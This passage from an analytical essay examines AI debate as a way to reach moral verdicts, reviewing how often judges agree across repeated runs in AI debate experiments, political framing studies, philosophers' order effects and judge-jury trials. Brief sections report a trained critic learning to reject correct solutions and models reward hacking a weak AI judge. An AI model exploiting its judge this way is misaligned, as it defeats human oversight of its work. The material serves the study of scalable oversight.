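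Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra votes made up for careless judging or weak speeches. Their analysis of the wrong verdicts suggests that the speeches mattered a lot. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In a second run, the debater might have found it. In 25% of the errors, judges had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence, and some debates had both problems.

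The researchers separately tested having the AI judge re-read the same debate. Taking the majority of three verdicts on the same transcript removed 19% of its errors, and further votes didn't help. Most of its errors therefore persisted on re-reading, although they might not have with new speeches.

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the researchers' code on 40 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and no selection of speeches. The judge was right on 33 questions after a debate and 16 without one, which supports the finding that debate helps when the judge can't read the story. But Fleming tested only one level of strength, so the replication doesn't settle whether strength was responsible for the accuracy. The sample was also small, giving the 82.5% accuracy after debate a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

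### Training both sides to win

Selecting the best speech leaves the model unchanged. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a small model, Llama3-8B, on debates against itself. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. They then trained the model to favour speeches that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a specially trained version of GPT-4 Turbo.

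The task was again to answer questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Training raised the model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained model debated than when two copies of the initial model did. The large gain in persuasive strength therefore guaranteed only a small increase in agreement. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, for example, the floor on agreement would rise from 0.63 to 0.67.

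The model seems to have learned more from training than the quirks of one judge. The win rates of its different versions under the trained judge had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates under GPT-4o, which had no special training. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51. The judges in the debate experiment therefore agreed about which debaters were stronger, but judges can rank debaters identically and still disagree about individual debates.

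The debaters' replies to each other didn't seem to matter much. The judge was as accurate after one round, when neither debater had seen the other's case, as after two. It was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time with speeches for both sides by advocates who never saw each other's arguments. Most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers. That weakens the analogy with Go, in which each player's moves force the other towards the most important part of the game tree.

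### Stronger speeches, mixed results

Later experiments on other tasks had less consistent results. In 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debates about coding problems and visual logic puzzles. Debaters chose their own answers, and a weaker model judged the debates. Debate gave less accurate verdicts than one-sided advocacy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, with no speeches, worked as well or better in nearly every condition.

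When two debaters each proposed a solution, adding their speeches changed 21% of the judge's verdicts, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. One-sided speeches changed only 4.6%. In one set of coding debates where both answers were wrong, the judge recognised this only 11% of the time, compared with 62% after one-sided speeches. Elasky and Nakasako think two confident debaters who answer each other's objections make it seem that one of them must be right. A two-sided moral debate could give the same impression when both cases are poor.

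They also strengthened both sides by having each debater choose the best of four speeches. On the puzzles, this raised the judge's accuracy in every debate condition, by 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points. The largest gain, from 72.6% to 80.1%, came when one debater defended a solution and the other criticised it. With one-sided speeches, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Debate accuracy didn't improve consistently on the coding problems.

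The table shows the lowest possible agreement between two runs, calculated from the accuracies in these experiments. For Elasky and Nakasako, it includes only the puzzle result just described, where the judge had to accept or reject a single solution. When two debaters propose solutions, the judge can also call both right or both wrong. Two wrong verdicts can then differ, so the lowest possible agreement is lower.

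| Experiment | Judge accuracy | Lowest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge, no debate | 48% | 0.50 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge, strongest debaters | 76% | 0.64 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges, strongest debaters | 88% | 0.79 |
| Arnesen and colleagues, average over training | 77% | 0.65 |
| Elasky and Nakasako, one speech drafted | 72.6% | 0.60 |
| Elasky and Nakasako, best of four speeches | 80.1% | 0.68 |

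The judge's ability may explain some of the inconsistency. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that a critic improved verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It made almost no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The judges in the other two pairs often just summarised the objections.

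In the three successful pairs, removing every speech after the critic's first left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged, so later exchanges added little random variation on these tasks. But the full and shortened debates contained the same solution and opening criticism, so this result doesn't measure how often separate runs agree. A new run could have a different opening criticism, the speech that seems to have mattered most.

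Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* varied the strength of each side separately. For each of 28 coding, logic and mathematics questions, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. A judge scored the combinations, so the researchers could calculate the results if either side chose the best of several attempts. Strengthening both sides produced correct solutions about as often as strengthening only the side that proposed them. With so few questions, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from also strengthening the critic.

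### When training makes verdicts predictable

Training against a weak judge can make verdicts more stable but less accurate. *Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on competition mathematics to propose solutions and to criticise them. The solutions improved during training, but the judge's verdicts got worse. The critic learned to attack correct solutions harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected them. The effect was stronger with the weaker of two judges. Wells and colleagues attributed it to rules that rewarded the critic for every rejection and gave it the last word. The results come from a single random seed, so another training run might have gone differently.

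In the extreme case, a judge who rejected every solution would have a run agreement of 1. If 60% of the solutions were correct, the judge's accuracy would be 40%, and the accuracy formula would give a minimum agreement of only 0.52.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had more success on harder mathematics questions. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the rewards, and reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model against a weaker judge that didn't change during training. Without a critic, the judge became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones as training continued, but its performance held up much longer when a critic was added. With a critic, the model's answers peaked at 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers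 rewarded correct answers directly.

These percentages measure how often the model solved the problem, so they can't be used in the formula for agreement, which uses the accuracy of the verdicts. The judge's steadier performance is more relevant because it suggests that training can make both sides stronger without making verdicts less accurate.

This depended on keeping the critic's speeches between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won almost every debate. The same model played both roles, so the debaters were equally able, but the critic's role had become much easier to win. In a moral debate, fixed speech lengths would keep one side from winning by writing more. The judge could still favour one role, so each advocate would also need to argue both sides in both speaking positions.

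Kenton and colleagues had the judge evaluate each transcript eight times and used the average verdict as the reward. An experimenter could use those eight verdicts to calculate the noise floor. When the researchers trained a critic to convince the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or because it rarely changed its mind. Inconsistent verdicts could also undermine training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that learning through debate can lose a disproportionate amount of accuracy when the judge's feedback is noisy.

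### Why moral questions may behave differently

Khan and colleagues chose questions that clearly had a right answer. Everyone who had read the story without a time limit had picked the same answer and called it unambiguous. One side therefore had better evidence in every debate, and stronger debaters could get better at finding it. On a finely balanced moral question, there may be no better evidence for stronger debaters to find.

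The judges also depended on the debaters for information. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. AI judges became less accurate when the researchers removed the quotes, and they were more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. An advocate in the doctor's case could quote the patient's notes to show that he made a threat, but no quote could show how much a promise of confidentiality should weigh against that threat.

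Even on factual questions, Kenton and colleagues describe their group's earlier results for debate as more mixed when the judge can see everything the debaters can. They also caution that debate may work differently on value judgements, because persuasive arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones without an objective truth to check them against.

Stronger advocates would not necessarily make moral verdicts random, because extra strength could consistently help one side for reasons unrelated to truth. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, drafts defending the wrong answer varied more in persuasiveness than drafts defending the right one. If two sides of a moral question differ in the same way, choosing from more drafts might help the side whose drafts vary more. The verdict would then become more stable as both advocates improved, even if neither side had better reasons.

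### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varied the strength of both advocates on questions without known answers and measured how often repeated runs gave the same verdict. Suttle and Lillis compared unequal advocates in their legal experiments, and Carro and colleagues averaged agreement over pairs of different models in their moral debates. An experiment that did both could use existing methods.

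An experiment could use 100 moral questions, including many on which the judge is divided before hearing any arguments. Two copies of one model would debate each question, both choosing their best speech from the same number of drafts (one, four or 16). Khan and colleagues found no further gain in persuasiveness from 32 drafts, though they had also changed the randomness setting. The experimenter would need to confirm that debaters with more drafts beat those with fewer when they swap sides. Speeches should be the same length regardless of the number of drafts, since Khan and colleagues found that longer arguments won more often.

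With ten runs per question at each level, the experiment would need 3,000 debates. Counting only sampling error, the estimated change in average agreement between two levels would have a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points, so the experiment could fairly reliably detect a change of 6 points or more. The judge should read every debate several times in both orders so that the experimenter can subtract the noise floor.

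At least two judges with opposite leanings should hear the same debates and report how far ahead the winner was, because the possible effects of strength described in the theory section predict different margins. If both judges' average margins moved towards the same side as the debaters got stronger, the stronger debaters might be presenting better reasons. The margins could also move this way because both judges are swayed by a certain style of argument, so the experimenter would need to test whether the movement remains when another model rewrites the speeches in plain language.

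The method of scoring many combinations of speeches would make a pilot study much cheaper. For a single round without replies, 50 speeches on each side give 2,500 possible debates. If an advocate draws $n$ speeches at random from its 50, with repeats allowed, and uses the best, the chance that it uses the speech ranked $k$ from the bottom is

$$\left(\frac{k}{50}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{50}\right)^n$$

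The experimenter could use these probabilities and the judge's verdicts to calculate how often runs would agree at any strength, without generating new speeches. But $n$ has to stay well below 50. The advocate would use its top speech 18% of the time at $n=10$ and 64% at $n=50$. At $n=50$, many supposedly separate runs would contain identical speeches, and verdicts would agree more often simply because the pool was too small.

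## Experiments with human judges

A person who has judged a debate can't judge it afresh, so experimenters usually collect one verdict from each person and check it against a known answer. This measures what persuades people on average. Few researchers have reported how often two people who judged the same debate agreed, though some published totals limit what that rate could be.

In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues collected verdicts from 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each person first chose between two general statements, such as that someone had or had not captured an image of a black hole. They then chose between two more specific statements on the same topic, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the people started with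 the wrong general belief.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among another 80 people, who heard a single AI adviser argue for either the true statement or the false one, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. More people switched answers after hearing the single adviser (42.5%) than after a debate (25%). Those who heard the single adviser switched about equally in both directions, while after a debate 20.7% of people moved to the true statement and 4.3% moved away from it.

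*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Thirty-four people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics judged 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o, and could question the debaters. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one adviser. They switched answers in 24% to 28% of debates, depending on their initial views, and in 35% to 38% of sessions with one adviser.

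In both experiments, adding an opponent made people change their minds less often, and a larger share of the changes were improvements. In a debate about a moral question, an experimenter could observe how often people changed their minds, but not whether the changes were improvements.

### Judges who start on opposite sides

Carro and colleagues' debates narrowed but didn't close the accuracy gap between people who started with the correct general belief and those who started with the wrong one. Before the debate, the first group was right about the specific statement 61.7% of the time and the second group 20.0%. Afterwards, the figures were 70.2% and 44.4%.

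The theory section's method for separating merit from leaning gives a rough comparison of the two. On the bell curve, 70.2% corresponds to 0.53 and 44.4% to −0.14. The average, 0.20, is the true side's advantage before a neutral judge. Half the difference, 0.34, is the pull of the judge's starting belief, which seems to have mattered more than which side was true. However, each group had only about 45 people, too few to be sure of that ranking, and the calculation assumes that both groups leaned equally strongly.

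In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1%, and sceptics' rose from 62.0% to 69.0%. The similar final scores don't show convergence, because the two groups started almost level. A judge's general view of the disease therefore had little to do with whether they got these particular claims right. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the groups reached the same verdicts, since they could have agreed on as few as 40% of the claims if they made their mistakes on different ones.

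### How often two people agreed

Accuracy alone sets only a low minimum for agreement between judges. By the formula from the previous section, two people judging the same question should agree at least 51% of the time if they are as accurate as Carro and colleagues' judges, and at least 58% if they are as accurate as Rahman and colleagues' judges.

The main results of the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues don't show how often people who read the same debate agreed, but their analysis of voting gives some indirect evidence. After collecting the data, they sorted 216 people into 72 trios whose members had all read the same debate. The trios' majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

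The majorities therefore gained 19.4 percentage points, while individual judges gained only 13.0. The two gains would have been identical if the members of each trio had always agreed. Suppose each judge is right with probability $a$, independently of the others. The majority of three is then right with probability $3a^2-2a^3$. A small increase in $a$ raises that probability $6a(1-a)$ times as much, which is three times the chance that two judges disagree. The observed ratio of the gains was about 1.5, which implies that two readers of the same debate disagreed about half the time, the rate expected from coin tosses.

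This estimate is rough, because with 72 trios the true rate of disagreement could easily be a third, and the calculation assumes the debate helped everyone by about the same amount. But the figures are hard to reconcile with judges who nearly always agreed.

Some participants discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes before giving a final verdict. About 10% of them changed sides, almost equally in both directions, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Discussion might make people surer of their verdicts, and perhaps more likely to repeat them, without making the verdicts more accurate.

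The agreement rate that Rahman and colleagues report is between people and AI judges. When GPT-4o judged the same claims under the same procedure, it agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of debates. Each was right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed on 58% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Giving the AI judge the person's demographic details and views on COVID-19 didn't raise agreement, which was then 66.1%. After sessions with a single adviser, the same details raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. This may be because people rely more on their background when they hear only one side.

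### An earlier experiment with human debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success with human judges. The debaters were also human, mostly members of New York University's debate team, and argued about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single expert who might be lying. At 84% accuracy, two verdicts on the same question should agree at least 73% of the time.

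Judges differed in skill. The best two were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some disagreement between judges on questions with known answers therefore comes from differences in skill, but nobody can rank judges this way on a moral question.

The judges in this experiment asked questions and decided when to stop, so their habits helped shape the debate. Two judges of the same question never had the same transcript, which was also true in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. With this format, an experimenter can't separate the effect of changing the judge from the effect of rerunning the debate.

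Judges also made errors by stopping too early. In 25% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and then stopped immediately. Like Scott Alexander, who was persuaded by whichever author he had read last, these judges might have changed their minds again after another round. Michael and colleagues suggested requiring at least one more round in both situations.

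Michael and colleagues also held more than one debate on some questions, so their records could be used to measure how often a second debate reversed the first verdict, although they treat every debate as independent in their main analysis. In 91% of debates, the judge began within five percentage points of an even split. They warned that debate might work differently when judges have strong views or when the question is political or ethical.

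### Changing the presentation of one side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how one side's presentation affects verdicts when the evidence stays the same. They used four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, using only facts from the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches, either the right side's or the wrong side's, in styles meant to exploit known biases in human judgement. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 debates, four of which were unaltered.

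The changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimated effects for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. One style also added a supporting reason, so it changed more than presentation.

Liu and colleagues had first tried each altered debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge switched towards the altered side and none switched away. The 8.6 points therefore measure how much a deliberate, pre-tested change can affect human judges. Ordinary differences in wording between two runs would probably affect them less.

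The figure is also an average of two effects that may not be equal. The first speaker won 66.9% of verdicts when the researchers had altered the first speaker's case and 49.7% when they had altered the opponent's, and the figure is half of that gap, 8.6 points. But in the unaltered debates the first speaker won 70.8%, more than in either altered group. If these percentages are accurate, the changes helped the second speaker a great deal and didn't help the first speaker. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, though, so this pattern could be due to chance.

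### What a shift of 8.6 points does to agreement

If a judge is evenly divided on a question and a change in one side's presentation raises that side's chance of winning by $\delta$, two runs that both favour that side agree with probability $\tfrac12+2\delta^2$. This is 0.515 for a shift of 8.6 points and 0.54 for 14.2 points, the top of the interval. If one run favours side A and the other favours side B, agreement at the 8.6-point shift is 0.485. Someone who looked only at agreement between runs could easily miss the effect, yet at that shift the majority of 101 such judges would choose the side with the altered presentation about 96% of the time.

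The result is very different if each judge always gives the same verdict when neither side is altered, with half picking A and half picking B. To move the total by 8.6 points, the altered speeches must then change the verdicts of at least 8.6% of the judges. At least 17.2% of judges would switch between a run altered for A and a run altered for B.

| Judges' behaviour without any alteration | Agreement if both runs favour the same side | Agreement if the runs favour opposite sides |
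|---|---|---|
| Every judge tosses a coin | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 1 | 0.83 or less |

Presentation hardly affects agreement in the top row, where agreement was already low, but it is the only thing that makes a judge inconsistent in the bottom row. Each of Liu and colleagues' participants gave a single verdict, so their data fit both rows. The effect is also larger on questions that aren't evenly balanced. If A normally wins 70% of runs, agreement is 0.58. A shift of this size raises agreement to 0.66 if it helps A and lowers it to 0.53 if it helps B.

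The unaltered debates give the best available estimate of how often people who read exactly the same words agree. In two of these debates, 24 of 32 judges picked the culprit, and in the other two, 13 of 40 did. Two judges picked at random from the same total would agree about 58% of the time, averaged across the two totals. Agreement on a single transcript could be higher, because each total combines two debates that may have split their judges differently.

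### Order, confidence and the reasons people gave

Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues read this as a large advantage for the first speaker. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, with the culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also reflect differences between the stories. The stories differed a lot in difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on a story about a missing quarterback to 29% on one about a missing briefcase. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of speaking order from that of difficulty.

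Only 30% of the people who read an altered debate correctly identified the biased side. Those who did picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the bias might make people less likely to be swayed by it. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased. Those who identified the biased side were also about as accurate as the others (52% compared with 51%).

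Confidence didn't reliably predict accuracy across these experiments. Carro and colleagues' most confident judges, who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. This helps to explain why weighting votes by confidence worked. But in the detective stories, people who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Experience of judging debates didn't improve accuracy.

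The written explanations show how two readers of the same debate can rely on different evidence. In a story about a stolen necklace, some judges relied on the marks that the culprit's pointed heels had left in a carpet, while others thought that a colonel's baggy suit had given him somewhere to hide it. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only four of the other 16. But a judge who had already settled on the culprit would naturally mention the heel marks, so these figures don't show that attending to physical evidence leads to better verdicts.

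### Opposing frames on questions of value

Experiments on political opinion come closer to moral debate, because the participants disagree about values and the questions have no known correct answer. Political scientists study frames, ways of presenting an issue that make one consideration seem the most important. For example, a planned rally by an extremist group can be presented as a matter of free speech or public safety. People tend to become more willing to allow the rally if they hear only the free speech frame, and less willing if they hear only the public safety frame.

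In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) compared the effects of one frame and two opposing frames on people's views about a hate group's rally and government spending on the poor. A single frame could pull people away from the position that suited their general principles. People who heard both frames tended to take that position, so their values predicted their answers better.

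In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman tested more combinations, using a similar rally and a proposal to limit urban growth. They had first asked other people which arguments seemed effective, so they could set strong frames against weak ones as well as against each other. Two opposing strong frames roughly cancelled, leaving average opinion near where it was without either. A strong frame beat a weak one, even when the weak one was repeated. Competition therefore removed the effect of framing only when the two sides were about equally strong on that issue. Two advocates who are evenly matched over many questions may still be unequal on a particular one.

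When two strong frames leave average opinion at 50%, at least three things could have happened. Suppose half the participants care most about free speech and half about safety, and before hearing any argument, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would allow the rally. The table gives invented figures for what might happen after they hear the arguments.

| Effect of hearing both frames | Free-speech group allowing the rally | Safety group allowing the rally | Agreement between any two people | Agreement within a group |
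|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frames cancel | 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| People return to their values | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Opinion scatters | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Average support and overall agreement are the same in every row, so a researcher has to measure people's values beforehand and look within each group to tell the outcomes apart. Sniderman and Theriault's results favour the middle row. Chong and Druckman's averages are compatible with it, since people with opposing values can return to them in opposite directions without changing the average.

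If people do return to their values, the same judge should usually give the same verdict after a second debate, at least 82% of the time with these numbers. A different judge might well disagree, as on the doctor's question in the section on measurement. The other two rows don't determine run agreement. Opinions could scatter because each person decides almost at random, or because different people focus on different arguments and would do so again. The framing experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers measured opinions after only one exposure.

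The result in the middle row might not hold for very strong AI advocates, because the participants in these studies read short, fixed arguments, and each frame appealed to one obvious value. A skilled advocate for banning the rally could argue that intimidation silences people, which appeals to the free-speech group's own value. If both advocates can do that for any judge, judges can no longer choose a side by returning to their values. No experiment has tested this with advocates of equal strength.

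### Philosophers and the order of cases

If ordinary judges are easily swayed, one remedy is to appoint people who have thought hard about moral questions. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order of moral cases affects philosophers' judgments less than other people's. Professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judged pairs of cases in different orders. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one case, a person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the person can stop it only by pushing someone into its path.

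The order in which people saw the cases changed their judgements by a similar amount in all three groups. The philosophers then said whether they accepted general principles related to the cases, such as the doctrine that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the cases substantially influenced those answers too.

Even if the philosophers reasoned well, their conclusions depended on which case they happened to see first. Someone who has just condemned pushing a person may judge diverting the trolley more harshly for the sake of consistency. It can be just as reasonable to start with the trolley diversion and reach a more lenient view of both cases.

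In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording on their answers. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or who said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

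These results concern the order of cases, not the order of speakers in a debate, but advocates often argue by comparison. In a debate about whether a doctor may break a confidence, one side might open with a priest who hears a confession and the other with a neighbour who overhears a threat. The philosophers had no opponent to point out that starting with a different case would have led to a different verdict. A good opponent might do so, and an experimenter could test whether that helps by presenting the same pairs of cases with and without a debate.

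### Asking the same person again

All of these comparisons need a baseline for how often people change their answers when asked the same moral question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The same people answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. On the controversial cases, people changed their responses around 10% to 18% of the time. Responses were less stable when people found the decision difficult or took longer over it.

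The noise floor depends on what counts as a change. If a change means that two answers from one person differ, the floor is 10% to 18%. If it means that an answer differs from the person's usual one, two randomly chosen answers would differ between 10% and 30% of the time. These people heard no advocates. A debate might make their answers more consistent by drawing attention to the same few considerations each time, or less consistent by making both sides attractive.

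A floor this high would make the results of human debates hard to interpret. If people reversed their verdicts on 25% of new runs, much or all of that could be noise. To measure the floor, an experimenter would have to ask people to judge the same transcript again after a delay. The delay has to be long enough for them to forget their first verdict, but short enough that they are unlikely to have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the debate.

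## Courts and debating competitions

No one decides the same trial twice, but researchers have collected second verdicts from other people who sat through it. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries tried in front of them in the 1950s. Judge and jury heard the same lawyers and witnesses, so the comparison measures how often they agreed after a single presentation of the case. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using 318 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. They asked each judge for a verdict before the jury gave its own.

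| | Both acquit | Both convict | Only judge convicts | Only jury convicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | 14% | 64% | 19% | 3% |
| Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–2001 | 13% | 62% | 19% | 6% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones, counting half of the hung juries, which couldn't reach a verdict, as convictions and half as acquittals. Spencer (2006) calculates in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* that the rates are 80% and 77% without the hung juries. Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62% of the time by chance, which makes these rates less impressive. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.47 for the earlier trials and 0.38 for the later ones.

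Much of the disagreement between judges and juries could come from a consistent difference in leniency. In the 1950s trials, judges would have convicted 83% of defendants and juries convicted 67%. With rates 16 points apart, they had to disagree in at least 16% of cases, and they disagreed in 22%. In the later trials, they disagreed in 25% of cases, and the difference in conviction rates accounts for 13 of those 25 points.

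Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries need stronger evidence than judges do before they convict. Judges rated the evidence for conviction from 1 to 7. In cases rated 4, judges would have convicted 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. Both rates were higher in cases rated 5, where judges would have convicted over 90% of the time and juries convicted nearly 80% of the time.

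*Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed in 79% of personal injury trials. When they disagreed, the jury was no more likely than the judge to side with the person suing, so a difference in leniency doesn't explain the disagreement in civil cases.

### Clear cases and close ones

Agreement between judge and jury depends heavily on how close the case is. In a subset of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, they agreed in 614 of the 675 cases that the judge called clear (91%), but in only 307 of the 516 that the judge called close (59%), according to an analysis by Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair that Spencer cites. If some judges rated the case after learning that the jury had disagreed with them, they may have been more likely to call it close, which would exaggerate the gap. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's AI judges agreed with one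 another more often on split appeals than judges and juries did in these close trials.

Confusion doesn't seem to be the main cause of disagreement. Eisenberg and colleagues found little evidence that complicated facts or law made disagreement more likely. Kalven and Zeisel offered another explanation, which Farrell and Givelber (2010) call liberation in *Liberation Reconsidered*. On this account, close evidence frees jurors from the dictates of the law, so they can act on values that the law leaves out. A finely balanced moral question resembles such a case, except that no law constrains the people judging it in the first place. If liberation is the right explanation, judges of a moral debate would often disagree because of their values, as they did in the invented example of the doctor's question.

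Judges and juries can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the strength of the evidence. When Spencer sorted their ratings of the evidence in the later trials into weak, medium and strong, the ratings matched only 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22.

### Three juries at one trial

A second jury is a better comparison than a judge, who has legal training and may know things about the defendant that the jury doesn't. In *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict*, Zeisel and Diamond (1978) studied 12 criminal trials in a federal court in Illinois. Peremptory challenges let a lawyer remove potential jurors without giving a reason, and the jurors removed this way stayed to watch the trial as a shadow jury. In 11 of the trials, a second shadow jury also watched, drawn at random from the people left in the jury pool.

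The shadow juries sat in the front row of the public seats and left the room whenever the real jury did. They saw the same exhibits, then deliberated in their own rooms for an average of more than two hours. The judge answered their questions as he would have answered a real jury's.

The randomly drawn juries would have convicted in all 11 trials, while the real juries convicted in five, acquitted in five and couldn't agree in one. The two kinds of jury therefore reached the same result in fewer than half the trials, though they heard the same words from the same advocates.

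The difference arose mostly because the randomly drawn jurors were more inclined to convict. On the first ballot, 80% of them voted guilty, compared with 64% of the real and removed jurors combined. Zeisel and Diamond suggest two reasons. The randomly drawn jurors knew that nobody would go to prison because of their vote, and unlike the others, they hadn't been questioned individually, which may impress on people how serious the task is.

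The removed jurors' votes count against the first reason. They knew their verdict had no consequences either, but 66% of them voted guilty, close to the real jurors' 61%. *Guilty or Not Guilty?* (1977) reports three studies of simulated juries in which people gave more guilty verdicts when they thought the consequences were real, which is also evidence against the first reason. If the questioning made the difference, something that happened before the first speech changed the verdicts of people from the same pool.

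The first ballots also show how often two jurors on the same jury agreed. In the ten trials where Zeisel and Diamond learned the real jury's vote, pairs of jurors agreed 65% of the time, averaged over the trials. The rate would have been about 54% if jurors had voted guilty just as often overall, but regardless of which trial they had heard.

A jury's final verdict hides most of this disagreement. In 225 earlier trials that Kalven and Zeisel studied, the first ballot was unanimous only 31% of the time, but 94.5% of the juries eventually reached a verdict. When most but not all jurors first voted guilty, the jury convicted 86% of the time, and when a minority did, it acquitted 91% of the time. Deliberation usually turned the first majority into a unanimous verdict, so the result depended largely on which 12 people served on the jury.

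To estimate how much this mattered, Zeisel and Diamond worked out who would have served if the lawyers had removed nobody. They combined the votes of the removed jurors with those of the real jurors who would have stayed, then used the 225 earlier trials to estimate the probability of conviction from the first ballot. The challenges had little effect in seven trials but lowered the chance of conviction by at least 13 percentage points in the other five. The largest change was in a politician's trial for extortion and tax evasion, where replacing six of the 12 jurors cut the estimated chance from 84% to 12%. The researchers had to guess a few of the votes, and 12 trials is a small sample, but both versions of the jury had the same evidence and lawyers' speeches.

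### What agreement implies about accuracy

Nobody knows the correct verdict in most trials, but Spencer shows that agreement still gives some information about accuracy. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently. The agreement rate is then $A=p^2+(1-p)^2$, as it was for two runs, and

$$p=\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\right)$$

For the later trials, with $A=0.769$, this gives an accuracy of 87%. For Kalven and Zeisel's trials, it gives 89%.

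Spencer argues that these figures are probably too high for juries. A judge and jury may make the same mistakes, for instance because they saw the same misleading witness, in which case some of their agreement is shared error. Judges may also be more accurate than juries. If they are 10 percentage points more accurate, the estimate for juries in the later trials falls from 87% to 82%.

The equation has a second solution: an agreement rate of 0.769 also fits two deciders who are each right 13% of the time. It is reasonable to dismiss that possibility in criminal trials, but harder to do so for a moral question on which all the judges might share a prejudice.

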